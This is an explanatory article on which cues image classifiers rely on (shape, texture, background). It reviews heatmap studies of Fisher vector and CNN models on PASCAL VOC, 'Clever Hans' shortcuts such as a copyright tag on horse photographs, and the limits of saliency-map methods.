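# Shape, texture and background: which visual cues image classifiers use

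## Shape, texture and context as cues, and how a classifier learns them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Johnson (2019), in slides for a university computer vision course, uses the labels cat, bird, deer, dog and truck. Most photographs have several properties that help narrow down the right label, and researchers call each of these a cue. In a photograph of a sheep in a field, the cues include the sheep's outline, its woolly surface, its off-white colour and the grass around it.

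It is hard to tell from the outside which cues a given classifier uses. Researchers have studied this with heatmaps that mark the pixels that contributed to a label such as "sheep", and with artificial images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The cues matter in practice because a classifier that relies on grass to recognise sheep will misclassify a sheep in a lorry, yet may still score well on an ordinary test.

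### Learning from labelled photographs

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixel values into one score per label. A last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The weights start with random values, so the network's answers are random before training.

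Training changes the network's weights. The software runs a batch of human-labeled photographs through the network and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives a sheep photograph a probability of 0.2 for "sheep", the loss is 1.61; at 0.9, it is 0.11. The software then uses calculus to work out which way to shift each weight to reduce the loss, shifts it slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Weinman, in *Readings*, an outline of readings for a computer vision course, describes training as "fitting" functions to example data.

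The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label. Any change to the weights that makes "sheep" more likely on pictures of sheep and less likely on other pictures lowers the loss, whether the network is using the sheep's outline, its wool or the grass around it.

Researchers test a trained classifier on labelled photographs that they did not use in training. Test accuracy is the share of these photographs that the classifier labels correctly. The test helps detect a network that has merely memorised its training pictures. It is much less useful for detecting a network that has learned an odd cue, because the test photographs normally come from the same source as the training ones and contain the same cue.

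### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, uses small filters, which are grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge. The network slides the same filter across the whole image, so the filter needs only 9 weights per colour channel, whatever the image's size. A layer that connects every pixel to every unit needs 256 weights per unit for an image of just 16 by 16 pixels, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calculates. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's output, which widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given unit. One 3-by-3 filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, and two in a row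 cover 5 by 5, as *Machine Learning* (2025) explains. A third extends this to 7 by 7. The growth is linear, and with enough layers the receptive field covers the entire image, according to *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024). Pooling widens the receptive field faster. It replaces each small block of outputs with its highest value or its mean, which shrinks the grid, so every later filter spans more of the original image. Many CNNs also average each filter's output over the full grid just before computing the final scores. The average preserves how strongly a pattern occurs but not where, so any information about the arrangement of parts must already be present in the units before that point. This design means a CNN could recognise a sheep either by assembling ears, muzzle and legs or by tallying patches of wool.

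*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of side 16 gives 196. The network maps the 768 numbers in each patch (16 × 16 × 3) to a vector and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where in the picture the patch belongs. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The sequence then passes through layers of self-attention. For each patch, the network computes how relevant every other patch is to it, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and builds the patch's new vector from a weighted mix of all of them. The first layer can therefore combine information from a patch with an ear and a patch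 with a hoof on the far side of the picture, whereas a CNN with small filters would need many layers to do so. The class token takes part in the same mixing, and the network computes the label from the token's final state. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that this design has little knowledge of images built in. When training starts, the position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, and the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from examples.

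### PASCAL VOC and ImageNet

Much of the evidence on cues comes from classifiers trained on one of two public collections of photographs. The older and smaller is PASCAL VOC, the dataset of a yearly competition that began in 2005 (PASCAL was a research network with European Union funding). Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe the 2007 edition in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*. It has 9,963 photographs from Flickr, with 5,011 for training and validation and 4,952 for testing, and covers 20 classes, such as aeroplane and television. Sheep are the rarest class, with 96 photographs in the training part and 97 in the test part.

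One photograph can contain a horse, a rider and a car, so single labels and plain accuracy are unsuitable here. The competition treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and scores it by average precision. For sheep, the classifier ranks all test photographs by its confidence that they contain a sheep. Precision at a given point in the ranking is the share of photographs down to that point that contain a sheep, and recall is the share of all sheep photographs found by then. Average precision is the mean of the precision at eleven levels of recall from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 2% because only about 2% of the test photographs contain a sheep.

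ImageNet is far larger. Its first version, in 2009, had over 3 million labelled images when the usual datasets had tens of thousands, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). By August 2014 it had grown to 14,197,122 images. In studies of cues, though, "ImageNet" nearly always means the 1,000-class subset used for a yearly competition from 2012 on. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that this subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep secret. The organisers collected pictures from search engines, with queries in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. A manual check of 1,500 test images found 5 wrong labels.

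Each ImageNet picture has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which of the two the label refers to. The competition therefore counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the algorithm's five best guesses (top-5). The stricter top-1 measure counts only the best guess. The list of classes is also unusual in that it includes 120 breeds of dog. Telling one terrier from another requires different information than telling a dog from a container ship.

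### The cues in a picture of a sheep

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) use "cue" for a property of the object and "feature" for what a network has learned, a useful distinction because the two are often confused. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. A sheep's shape therefore includes the line of its jaw against its neck as well as the edge of its back against the sky. The silhouette is only the outer boundary, filled with one colour.

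Shape can also be divided by scale. Global shape is the arrangement of the parts, here a heavy body on four thin legs with a head at one end. Local shape is the form of a small part, such as an ear, a hoof or a short stretch of edge. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an iPod and a comic book. Both are rectangles, so global shape hardly distinguishes them, but local shapes do, such as the iPod's buttons and the comic book's printed panels.

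Texture is a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region. Every piece of the fleece has much the same mix of light and dark curls, and someone who sees only a small square can still tell it is wool. Kim and colleagues base their definition on this property, saying that a texture such as a honeycomb remains recognisable when cut into patches of various sizes. Colour is the hue itself, regardless of where it lies or what pattern it forms, and converting the photograph to grey removes it. Context is everything outside the object, which for the sheep includes the grass, the fence, the sky and perhaps a dog.

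Images usually contain plenty of context around an object. Russakovsky and colleagues report that a single object takes up 35.8% of the image in the average ImageNet category, and 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. People use context too. The PASCAL VOC organisers marked some objects as "difficult" and left them out of the scoring, and one reason for the mark was that an annotator needed a good deal of context to identify the object.

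The boundaries between these cues are blurred, which is where some of the later disagreements start. A single bottle has a shape, but a photograph of many bottles side by side has roughly the same statistics everywhere, which makes it a texture by the definition that Geirhos and colleagues adopt. They used such pictures as the "bottle" texture in their experiments. A distant flock of sheep on a hillside is a texture in the same sense, while a single curl of wool, seen up close, is a small curved contour and therefore local shape. Context overlaps with the other cues because it is defined by where a cue is rather than what kind it is, so the grass around a sheep is context as well as texture and color. The sheep's outline is also part of the background, since blacking out the sheep leaves a sheep-shaped hole in the field.

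Definitions also differ between research groups. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, count fine surface detail and rapid local variation as texture, along with repeating patterns. By that definition, the slit pupil of the sheep's eye could count as texture, even though it has a clear contour and isn't a repeating pattern. Two experiments that both report on "texture" can therefore have removed different things from the image.

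### Boats on water, cars on roads

Context can become a strong cue because of how people collect photographs. To find boats for PASCAL VOC, the organisers searched Flickr for "boat" and related words such as "marina", "canal", "river" and "lake". For cars, the words included "street", "road" and "lane". The organisers wanted objects in natural surroundings, which help indicate what the object is.

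Suppose that 95% of boat photographs show water and 95% of car photographs show road, while the other 5% of each show the opposite background (boats on trailers, cars on a quay). A model that labels every photograph with water "boat" and every photograph with road "car" would get 950 of each right, or 95%, on a test set of 1,000 boats and 1,000 cars from the same source. If the backgrounds were swapped in a randomly chosen half of the photographs, about 950 right answers would become wrong and about 50 wrong ones would become right. The model would then get about 1,000 of the 2,000 right, which is no better than chance. If all the backgrounds were swapped, it would get only the 100 original exceptions right. A second model that used only the vehicle's shape, and got 90% right whatever the background, would score lower than the first on the original test set but higher on both altered versions.

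| Backgrounds swapped | Model that uses only the background | Model that uses only shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Half | 50% | 90% |
| All | 5% | 90% |

The background model would score 0% only if every boat were on a road and every car were by the water.

The background model scores higher than the other model on the ordinary test, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick it. Training would also tend to favor the background, since it is the more reliable cue in these photographs. This becomes a problem only under a distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is later used on. Examining the errors would have revealed the model's reliance on background, because it fails on exactly the boats on trailers and the cars on quays, but a single accuracy figure does not show which images were misclassified.

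### Preference, reliance and competence

The question "Does this classifier use shape or texture?" can mean at least three different things, and experiments that seem to contradict each other have sometimes tested different ones.

A classifier's preference is the cue it follows when two cues point to different classes. If a sheep's outline is filled with elephant skin, answering "sheep" shows a preference for shape and answering "elephant" shows a preference for texture. Reliance is the accuracy a classifier loses when someone removes a cue from ordinary pictures, for instance by blurring the wool. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates preference from reliance in similar terms, and cautions that the loss also depends on how much useful information the blurring destroyed. A big drop can therefore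 mean that the classifier depends on the cue or just that the blur was too strong. Competence is how well the classifier can recognise objects from one cue alone, such as a sheep from its silhouette.

Made-up scores can show how preference, reliance and competence differ. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each label and picks the label with the highest total. Wool adds 3 points to "sheep" and a sheep's outline adds 2. Elephant skin and an elephant's outline likewise add 3 and 2 points to "elephant", and clutter in the picture always gives some third label 1.5. A sheep's outline with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "sheep", so this classifier prefers texture. An ordinary sheep gets 5 points for "sheep". Without its wool it gets 2, and without its outline it gets 3. Both totals still beat 1.5, so removing either cue does not lower accuracy. The classifier is competent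 with both cues and relies on neither by itself, because each can stand in for the other.

If the clutter is instead worth 2.5 points, the classifier still labels the conflicting image "elephant", so its preference is unchanged. But it now gets a sheep without its wool wrong, because the outline's 2 points are fewer than the clutter's 2.5. Its reliance on texture has gone from none to total, since it can no longer recognise a sheep by outline alone.

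If a sheep's wool and outline were the only cues in an image, removing the wool would leave only the outline, so testing whether a classifier relies on wool would also test whether it can recognise outlines. Real photographs contain more cues. When the wool is blurred, the classifier can still use the grass, the colour and the legs, but a test of competence with outlines removes those too. A classifier can therefore lose no accuracy when the wool is blurred and still fail on a bare silhouette.

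Preference is the easiest of the three to misread because it is a proportion. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of conflicting images and the texture in 2%. It follows shape four times as often as texture, but so does a model that scores 80% and 20% and is ten times as good at recognising either. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. A score that sets shape against texture goes up just as readily when a model gets worse at texture as when it gets better at shape.

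## 2016: heatmaps compare a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network

Researchers can look for the cue behind a classifier's answer with a heatmap, which traces the classifier's score back to the pixels that produced it. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared heatmaps for two models that recognise the 20 PASCAL VOC classes: a convolutional network and a Fisher vector classifier, a type of model that was common before deep learning. In photographs of sheep, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the wool, while the network's highlighted the outline. The team concluded that the network did better on sheep because it could model their shape. The heatmaps also showed that the Fisher vector classifier used a copyright tag to recognise horses. The horse finding has held up well, but the evidence for the sheep finding is much weaker.

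### How a Fisher vector summarises an image

A Fisher vector is a long list of numbers that summarises all the small patches in an image. The approach comes from texture research. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition, Description, and Segmentation*, explain that researchers first pooled local measurements, ignoring their order, to describe textures, and that the same summaries later proved useful for objects and faces.

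The software first shrinks the photograph to at most 480 pixels on its longer side and converts it to grey, so this classifier cannot use colour. It then covers the image with a dense grid of overlapping square patches, about 69,000 in an average test image. The patches are 16, 24, 32 or 40 pixels wide, large enough for a tuft of wool or a hoof but seldom for a whole sheep. For each patch, the software computes a SIFT descriptor, a standard description of local edges. It divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which a standard compression step reduces to 80.

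The software then builds a vocabulary of typical patches by fitting a Gaussian mixture to descriptors from the training photographs. The mixture is a set of 256 overlapping bell-shaped clouds, called components, in the 80-dimensional space of descriptors. Each component has a mean m, a spread s and a weight w, which is the share of all descriptors that it accounts for. One component might cover patches of curly wool, and another might cover horizontal edges.

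For every descriptor l and every component, the software computes γ, the probability that l belongs to that component, and then three kinds of deviation:

- weight: (γ − w) / √w
- mean: γ(l − m) / (s√w)
- spread: γ((l − m)²/s² − 1) / √(2w)

Suppose a descriptor has one number instead of 80, and a component has w = 0.25, m = 10 and s = 2. A patch with the value 14 that certainly belongs to this component (γ = 1) gives 1.5 for the weight, 4 for the mean and 4.24 for the spread. A patch with the value 6, also with γ = 1, gives 1.5, −4 and 4.24. The averages over the two patches are 1.5, 0 and 4.24. This means that patches of this type are more common in this image than in the training photographs, centre on the usual value, and vary more than usual. With 80 numbers per descriptor and 256 components, the full list has about 41,000 entries.

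The Fisher vector averages these deviations over all patches, so it does not depend on where each patch was in the image. A set of descriptors from a sheep gives the same average whether the legs are below the body or above it. The plain Fisher vector therefore contains no information about global shape, but it does contain some about local shape, because each descriptor preserves the layout of edges inside its patch.

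The toolkit in the 2016 study restores some information about position. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how it computes one Fisher vector for the whole image, one for each of three strips and one for each quarter, then joins all eight end to end. The classifier can therefore weigh a pattern in the bottom-left quarter differently from the same pattern in the top right. The eight regions give only a rough position and are too coarse to encode the outline of a sheep.

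The software then normalises the list in two steps. It replaces each entry with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, so that a few large entries do not swamp the rest. It then rescales the list so that the squares of its entries add up to one. For each class, a separate linear support vector machine multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products. A high total for "sheep" means the photograph probably contains a sheep.

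### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. (Sebastian Bach, the lead author, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.) LRP starts with the classifier's score for one class, which is called relevance, and works backwards through the model, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. The method requires total relevance to be conserved from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

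The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contribution. If input i contributed z_ij to unit j, and all contributions to j sum to z_j, then i receives the fraction z_ij/z_j of j's relevance. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 2 and contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. With the same relevance and contributions of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, it passes back 3 and −1, and the negative value marks evidence against the class.

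This rule produces very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. With 3 and −2.9 the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 2 turns into 60 and −58. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a constant ε to the denominator (or subtracting it, if the sum is negative). With ε = 1, the same neuron passes back about 5.45 and −5.27, which add up to only 0.18. Most of the relevance has been absorbed by ε, so conservation no longer holds. Even the neuron with contributions of 3 and 1 now passes back 1.2 and 0.4, a total of 1.6 instead of 2. Lapuschkin and colleagues still used ε = 100 for the Fisher vector classifier because it gave the best heatmaps in their tests.

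For the deep network they used a different rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. It divides twice the unit's relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts the unit's relevance across the negative ones. For contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, this gives 4 and −2, where the basic rule gave 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, so conservation alone does not determine what a heatmap should look like. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example of a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign, so no input could count as evidence against the class.

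LRP can trace relevance through the deep network to single pixels, but in the Fisher vector classifier it stops at the patch, and the software spreads the patch's relevance evenly over all its pixels. If the useful information in a 40-pixel patch is the edge of the sheep's back, the heatmap still highlights the whole square, including the wool.

The team checked whether the Fisher vector heatmaps highlighted patches that affected the classifier's score. They replaced descriptors with random draws from the Gaussian mixture, starting with the most relevant, and the score fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order. This result supports the heatmaps, but only weakly, because a random order is easy to beat.

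### The two models and their scores

The team trained the Fisher vector classifier on the training and validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. The network was CaffeNet, an early CNN already trained on the ImageNet classes. The team gave it 20 new outputs and fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training, on 11,530 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, padded it to a square by repeating the border pixels, and cut out five overlapping crops of 227 by 227 pixels. Adding a mirror image of each crop gave 115,300 training examples.

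On the 2007 test photographs, the network reached a mean average precision of 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier reached 59.99%. The second figure comes from the preprint, *Analyzing Classifiers* by Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), and matches the average of the classifier's 20 class scores. The conference version of the study prints 55.99%, which must be a misprint.

### Sheep, boats and horses

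The network scored much higher than the Fisher vector classifier on sheep, at 74.04% against 49.58%. In the study's heatmaps for two sheep photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance covers the wool, with some positive relevance on the grass and some negative relevance on a human face. Much of the network's relevance lies along the border of the sheep, with none on the grass, the face or the wool. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network scores better mostly because it can model the exact shape of the sheep. They also noted that wool is harder to detect at the network's lower resolution.

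The two models scored much closer on boats, 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier, but their heatmaps were again very different. The network's relevance was on the boat, and the Fisher vector classifier's was on the water below it. When heatmaps were averaged over many boat photographs, the network's relevance was in the middle of the picture and the Fisher vector classifier's was at the bottom. The team predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do far worse on boats out of the water. They did not test this in 2016, but in 2019 they tried both models on a shipwreck on land. The network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat", while the Fisher vector classifier classified it as "aeroplane". The Fisher vector classifier also treated some boats as evidence against "boat" because they hid part of the water. The shipwreck is only one example,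 but the 2019 study found that the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in almost all the boat photographs.

The two models scored almost the same on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%. On one horse photograph, nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell in the bottom-left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. When the researchers erased the tag and ran both models again, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap changed completely, while the network's hardly changed.

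### Clever Hans classifiers

The 2019 study named this kind of behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. A Clever Hans classifier gets the right answers from a cue its makers never meant it to use.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag in about a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets. The tagged photographs came from a single online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag. In one example, the Fisher vector classifier recognised a horse when the tag was present but not after the team erased it. The classifier also classified a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse, but only when the team pasted the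 tag onto it.

This is good evidence because it does not depend on LRP being right. The researchers used the heatmap to decide where to look, and the edited photographs then showed that the tag changed the classifier's answer.

The Fisher vector classifier must have had other ways to recognise horses in photographs without the tag, because the tag alone cannot explain an average precision of 80.45%. A classifier that used only the tag and ranked photographs without it at random would find a fifth of the horses with perfect precision. That covers three of the eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2), but it would do badly at the other eight, so its average precision would be roughly 30%.

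The team looked for these using a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It shrinks every heatmap for a class to a grid of 20 by 20 values, links each heatmap to those most similar to it, and searches for groups with few links between them. For horses, it found four groups. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, on show-jumping hurdles in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. The same analysis of the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it takes up so few pixels.

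The paper suggests two reasons why the tag affected only the Fisher vector classifier. This classifier has separate weights for each region of the image, including the bottom-left quarter, where the tag usually is. It also learned only from a small dataset, whereas the network had already learned filters from ImageNet before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. ImageNet has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse).

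But the network also relied on a Clever Hans cue. SpRAy identified a group of aeroplane photographs in which relevance lay along the top and bottom borders, where preprocessing had added padding by repeating the border pixels. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight usually has plain sky at its edges, so this padding creates smooth blue bands. The score for "aeroplane" dropped sharply when the researchers padded the photographs with random noise instead, and it rose when they added evenly coloured bands to photographs without aeroplanes. They had missed this cue when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

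### Relevance outside and inside the object

Single heatmaps make for good examples, but it is hard to compare classes with them. The 2016 study therefore defined an outside-inside relevance ratio, using the rectangles that the PASCAL VOC organisers had drawn around each object:

μ = (mean relevance per pixel outside the rectangles) / (mean relevance per pixel inside them)

A ratio of 1 means an average background pixel counts as much as an average pixel inside the rectangle. The table gives μ for nine classes, with the average precision of both models.

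| Class | Fisher vector: precision | Network: precision | Fisher vector: μ | Network: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 80.96% | 86.30% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Dining table | 58.06% | 64.62% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
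| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The Fisher vector classifier has high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, as one would expect if it uses the water and sky around them. Its ratio for sheep is low because their wool lies inside the rectangle. The ratio therefore helps show whether a classifier uses the object or its surroundings, but not whether it uses the object's texture or its shape.

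Averaged over all 20 classes, the deep network relies less on context than the Fisher vector classifier, with a μ of about 0.30 against 0.43, but its ratio is higher in eight classes. These ratios do not support the stronger conclusion by Lapuschkin and colleagues that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. The network's reliance on context seems strongest indoors. The 2019 study points out that chairs, sofas and dining tables often appear in the same photographs, so a network can learn to treat a table as evidence for a chair. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) noticed that even a chandelier counted towards "chair". The network is also no more accurate than the Fisher vector classifier on chairs and sofas, which suggests that it uses the rest of the room when it cannot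 recognise the furniture.

Even when the ratio is low, much of the relevance can lie on context, since μ compares averages per pixel and most pixels lie outside the object. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the image and all relevance is positive, the network's ratio of 0.28 for boats would put about 46% of the relevance outside the rectangle. Rectangles also contain background, especially around a slanting object such as an aeroplane taking off.

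The ratio can miss small cues. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio is 0.40 for horses, barely above its 0.38 for cows, although the horse class had the copyright tag and the study reports no similar cue for cows. The network's lowest ratio, 0.09, is for aeroplanes, the class in which it used the padding.

The team also compared CaffeNet with two other CNNs on ImageNet photographs and found that GoogLeNet, which is deeper and more accurate, used much less context. They thought depth might not be the only reason, because GoogLeNet also has different kinds of layers.

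### How much the sheep heatmaps prove

The claim that the network recognised sheep by their shape is based mainly on two photographs. The study has average heatmaps for boats and horses, and an edited photograph for horses, but it has neither for sheep. Nobody tested whether blurring the fleece or distorting the outline would change the network's classification.

The two classifiers also differed in too many ways to show that depth made the difference. The Fisher vector classifier received grey photographs at up to 480 pixels, while the network received colour ones at 256. Halving the resolution removes fine curls of wool but leaves the outline mostly intact, so a network might rely on the outline only because little of the wool's texture remained. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet and trained on more than twice as many PASCAL VOC photographs.

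Pretraining on ImageNet could explain much of the 24-point gap that the authors attribute to shape. The network's biggest leads were for birds and dogs, at about 35 and 34 points, and ImageNet includes many dog breeds. To separate these explanations, the authors would have needed to train a network only on PASCAL VOC, or on the same grey, high-resolution images as the Fisher vector classifier, but they did neither.

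A few months later, Bach and other members of the same team re-examined the two models with a finer version of LRP, which used the layout of the SIFT cells to place relevance more precisely within each patch. They found that both classifiers seemed to rely more on hard edges than on texture. For chairs, the finer heatmaps indicated that the Fisher vector classifier mostly used the structure of the chair itself, which the coarse ones had obscured. This does not fit well with the earlier contrast between wool and contour. Both results could be true, since a fleece has few hard edges and sheep may be an exception. But the finer analysis also relies on interpreting example pictures, and it doesn't count how often either classifier used edges.

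Even if the network's relevance does lie on the outline, the network may be using only local shape, not global shape. An outline consists of many short stretches of edge. A network could detect pieces such as a woolly curve and part of a leg, then add up the evidence without using information about how they fit together. Its heatmap would still trace the whole sheep.

### Heatmaps that resemble edge drawings

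A more basic worry is that some heatmaps trace outlines regardless of what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several heatmap methods from the same broad family as LRP. It found that some produce heatmaps that depend on neither the model nor its training data, much like an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training.

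In their main check, the researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and redraw the heatmap (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal along the way, but with one method, gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible to the end. A second check trains a network on randomly assigned labels, so that it can learn nothing useful about the classes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods still drew a sensible-looking explanation for a handwritten zero, although the network was only guessing. Only two of the methods passed both checks in full.

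Basic LRP should fail the check in the same way as gradient times input, because the two methods give the same values in any network whose units output their sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the rate at which the score changes with it. If both weights are 1 in the earlier example of a neuron with contributions of 3 and 1, and the neuron's output of 4 is halved to give a score of 2, then the score changes by 0.5 when either input changes by 1. Gradient times input therefore gives 1.5 and 0.5, as the basic LRP rule did. The methods match throughout the network because LRP divides by each unit's sum, which cancels the unit's own output.

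The network's heatmaps in the 2016 study came from the rule that separates positive from negative contributions, so this result does not automatically apply to them. But that rule may have its own weakness. Suppose that, under the positive part of the rule alone, one unit passes 60% of its relevance to the left input and 40% to the right, while another splits its relevance evenly. After one layer, the share on the left differs by 10 percentage points depending on which unit held the relevance. After a second layer with the same proportions, the difference is 1 point (56% against 55%). With enough layers, the heatmap would look nearly the same for every class. The negative part of the rule can counteract this, so the example shows a risk but does not prove that the sheep heatmaps are affected.

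The checks also have limits. Their results depend on how two heatmaps are compared. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that for some methods, numerical measures showed a clear change between heatmaps that looked almost the same. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which still uses the check, calculates two kinds of correlation, and one fell more steeply than the other when the classification layer was randomised. Some resemblance between the heatmaps is also expected because they are made from the same photograph, with its edges in the same places.

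One of the sheep photographs gives some evidence that the heatmap does more than detect edges. It includes a human face, which a pure edge detector would have marked, but the network's heatmap gave the face no relevance. So the heatmap probably picked out the sheep from its surroundings. But the sheep's outline is likely to be the sharpest edge in the picture, and a method that tends to highlight edges would favour it over the fleece even if the network used both. The heatmap is therefore least reliable for telling whether the network used the wool or the outline.

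To find out which cues a classifier uses, researchers have to change the photographs and see whether the label changes too, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues altered images to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the CNNs mostly chose the label that matched the texture.

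## 2016 to 2019: evidence for shape and for texture in deep networks

The 2016 heatmaps that traced the outlines of sheep fitted the usual account of how deep networks recognise objects, in which early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels and car windows, and late layers combine the parts into whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis and contrasted it with a texture hypothesis, which holds that textures matter more to a CNN than an object's global shape. Between 2015 and 2019 researchers published evidence for both hypotheses. Much of it looks contradictory, partly because the experiments compared shape with different things and rarely separated local from global shape.

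### Human-like judgements of shape

Some of the best evidence for shape came from psychologists. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three CNNs trained on ImageNet: CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, a plain stack of 19 layers with small filters. They first showed the networks drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 points on grey versions and by about 30 more on black silhouettes, to roughly 40%. Guessing would give less than 2%. People did about 20 points better than the networks on silhouettes, although they saw each one for only a tenth of a second.

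The other experiments measured which images produced similar outputs. One used nine invented shapes that combined three proportions (tall, square and wide) with three kinds of form (spiky, smooth and blocky). People judge two spiky shapes to be alike even if one is tall and the other wide. Simple models that compare pixels mostly grouped the shapes by proportion, while the top layers of the deep networks grouped them much as people do. Another experiment used 54 photographs that paired objects of similar shape from different categories. The networks' outputs correlated with people's judgements of shape at 0.3 to 0.4, which is close to the maximum possible given how much people disagreed with each other. The outputs correlated less well with people's judgements of category.

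These results show that CNNs trained only to label photographs learn to use shape. They do not show a preference for shape over texture, because a silhouette has no competing texture. They also do not establish that the networks use global shape, such as overall proportions. A network that responded only to local shape, such as spikes and smooth surfaces, could have grouped the nine invented shapes in the same way. The match with people also has limits, as *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* later found that a model built specifically for shape predicted people's judgements of new shapes better than recognition CNNs did.

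### A test from child psychology

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published a test of how children learn names. As Scientific American describes it, an experimenter showed a child a small, blue, wooden, U-shaped toy, said "This is a dax," and then asked which of several other toys were daxes. Some of these toys had the same shape but a different size or material, and others had the same size and texture but a different shape. According to a grant summary on Grantome, two- and three-year-olds and adults all extended the name to objects of the same shape, regardless of texture or size. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

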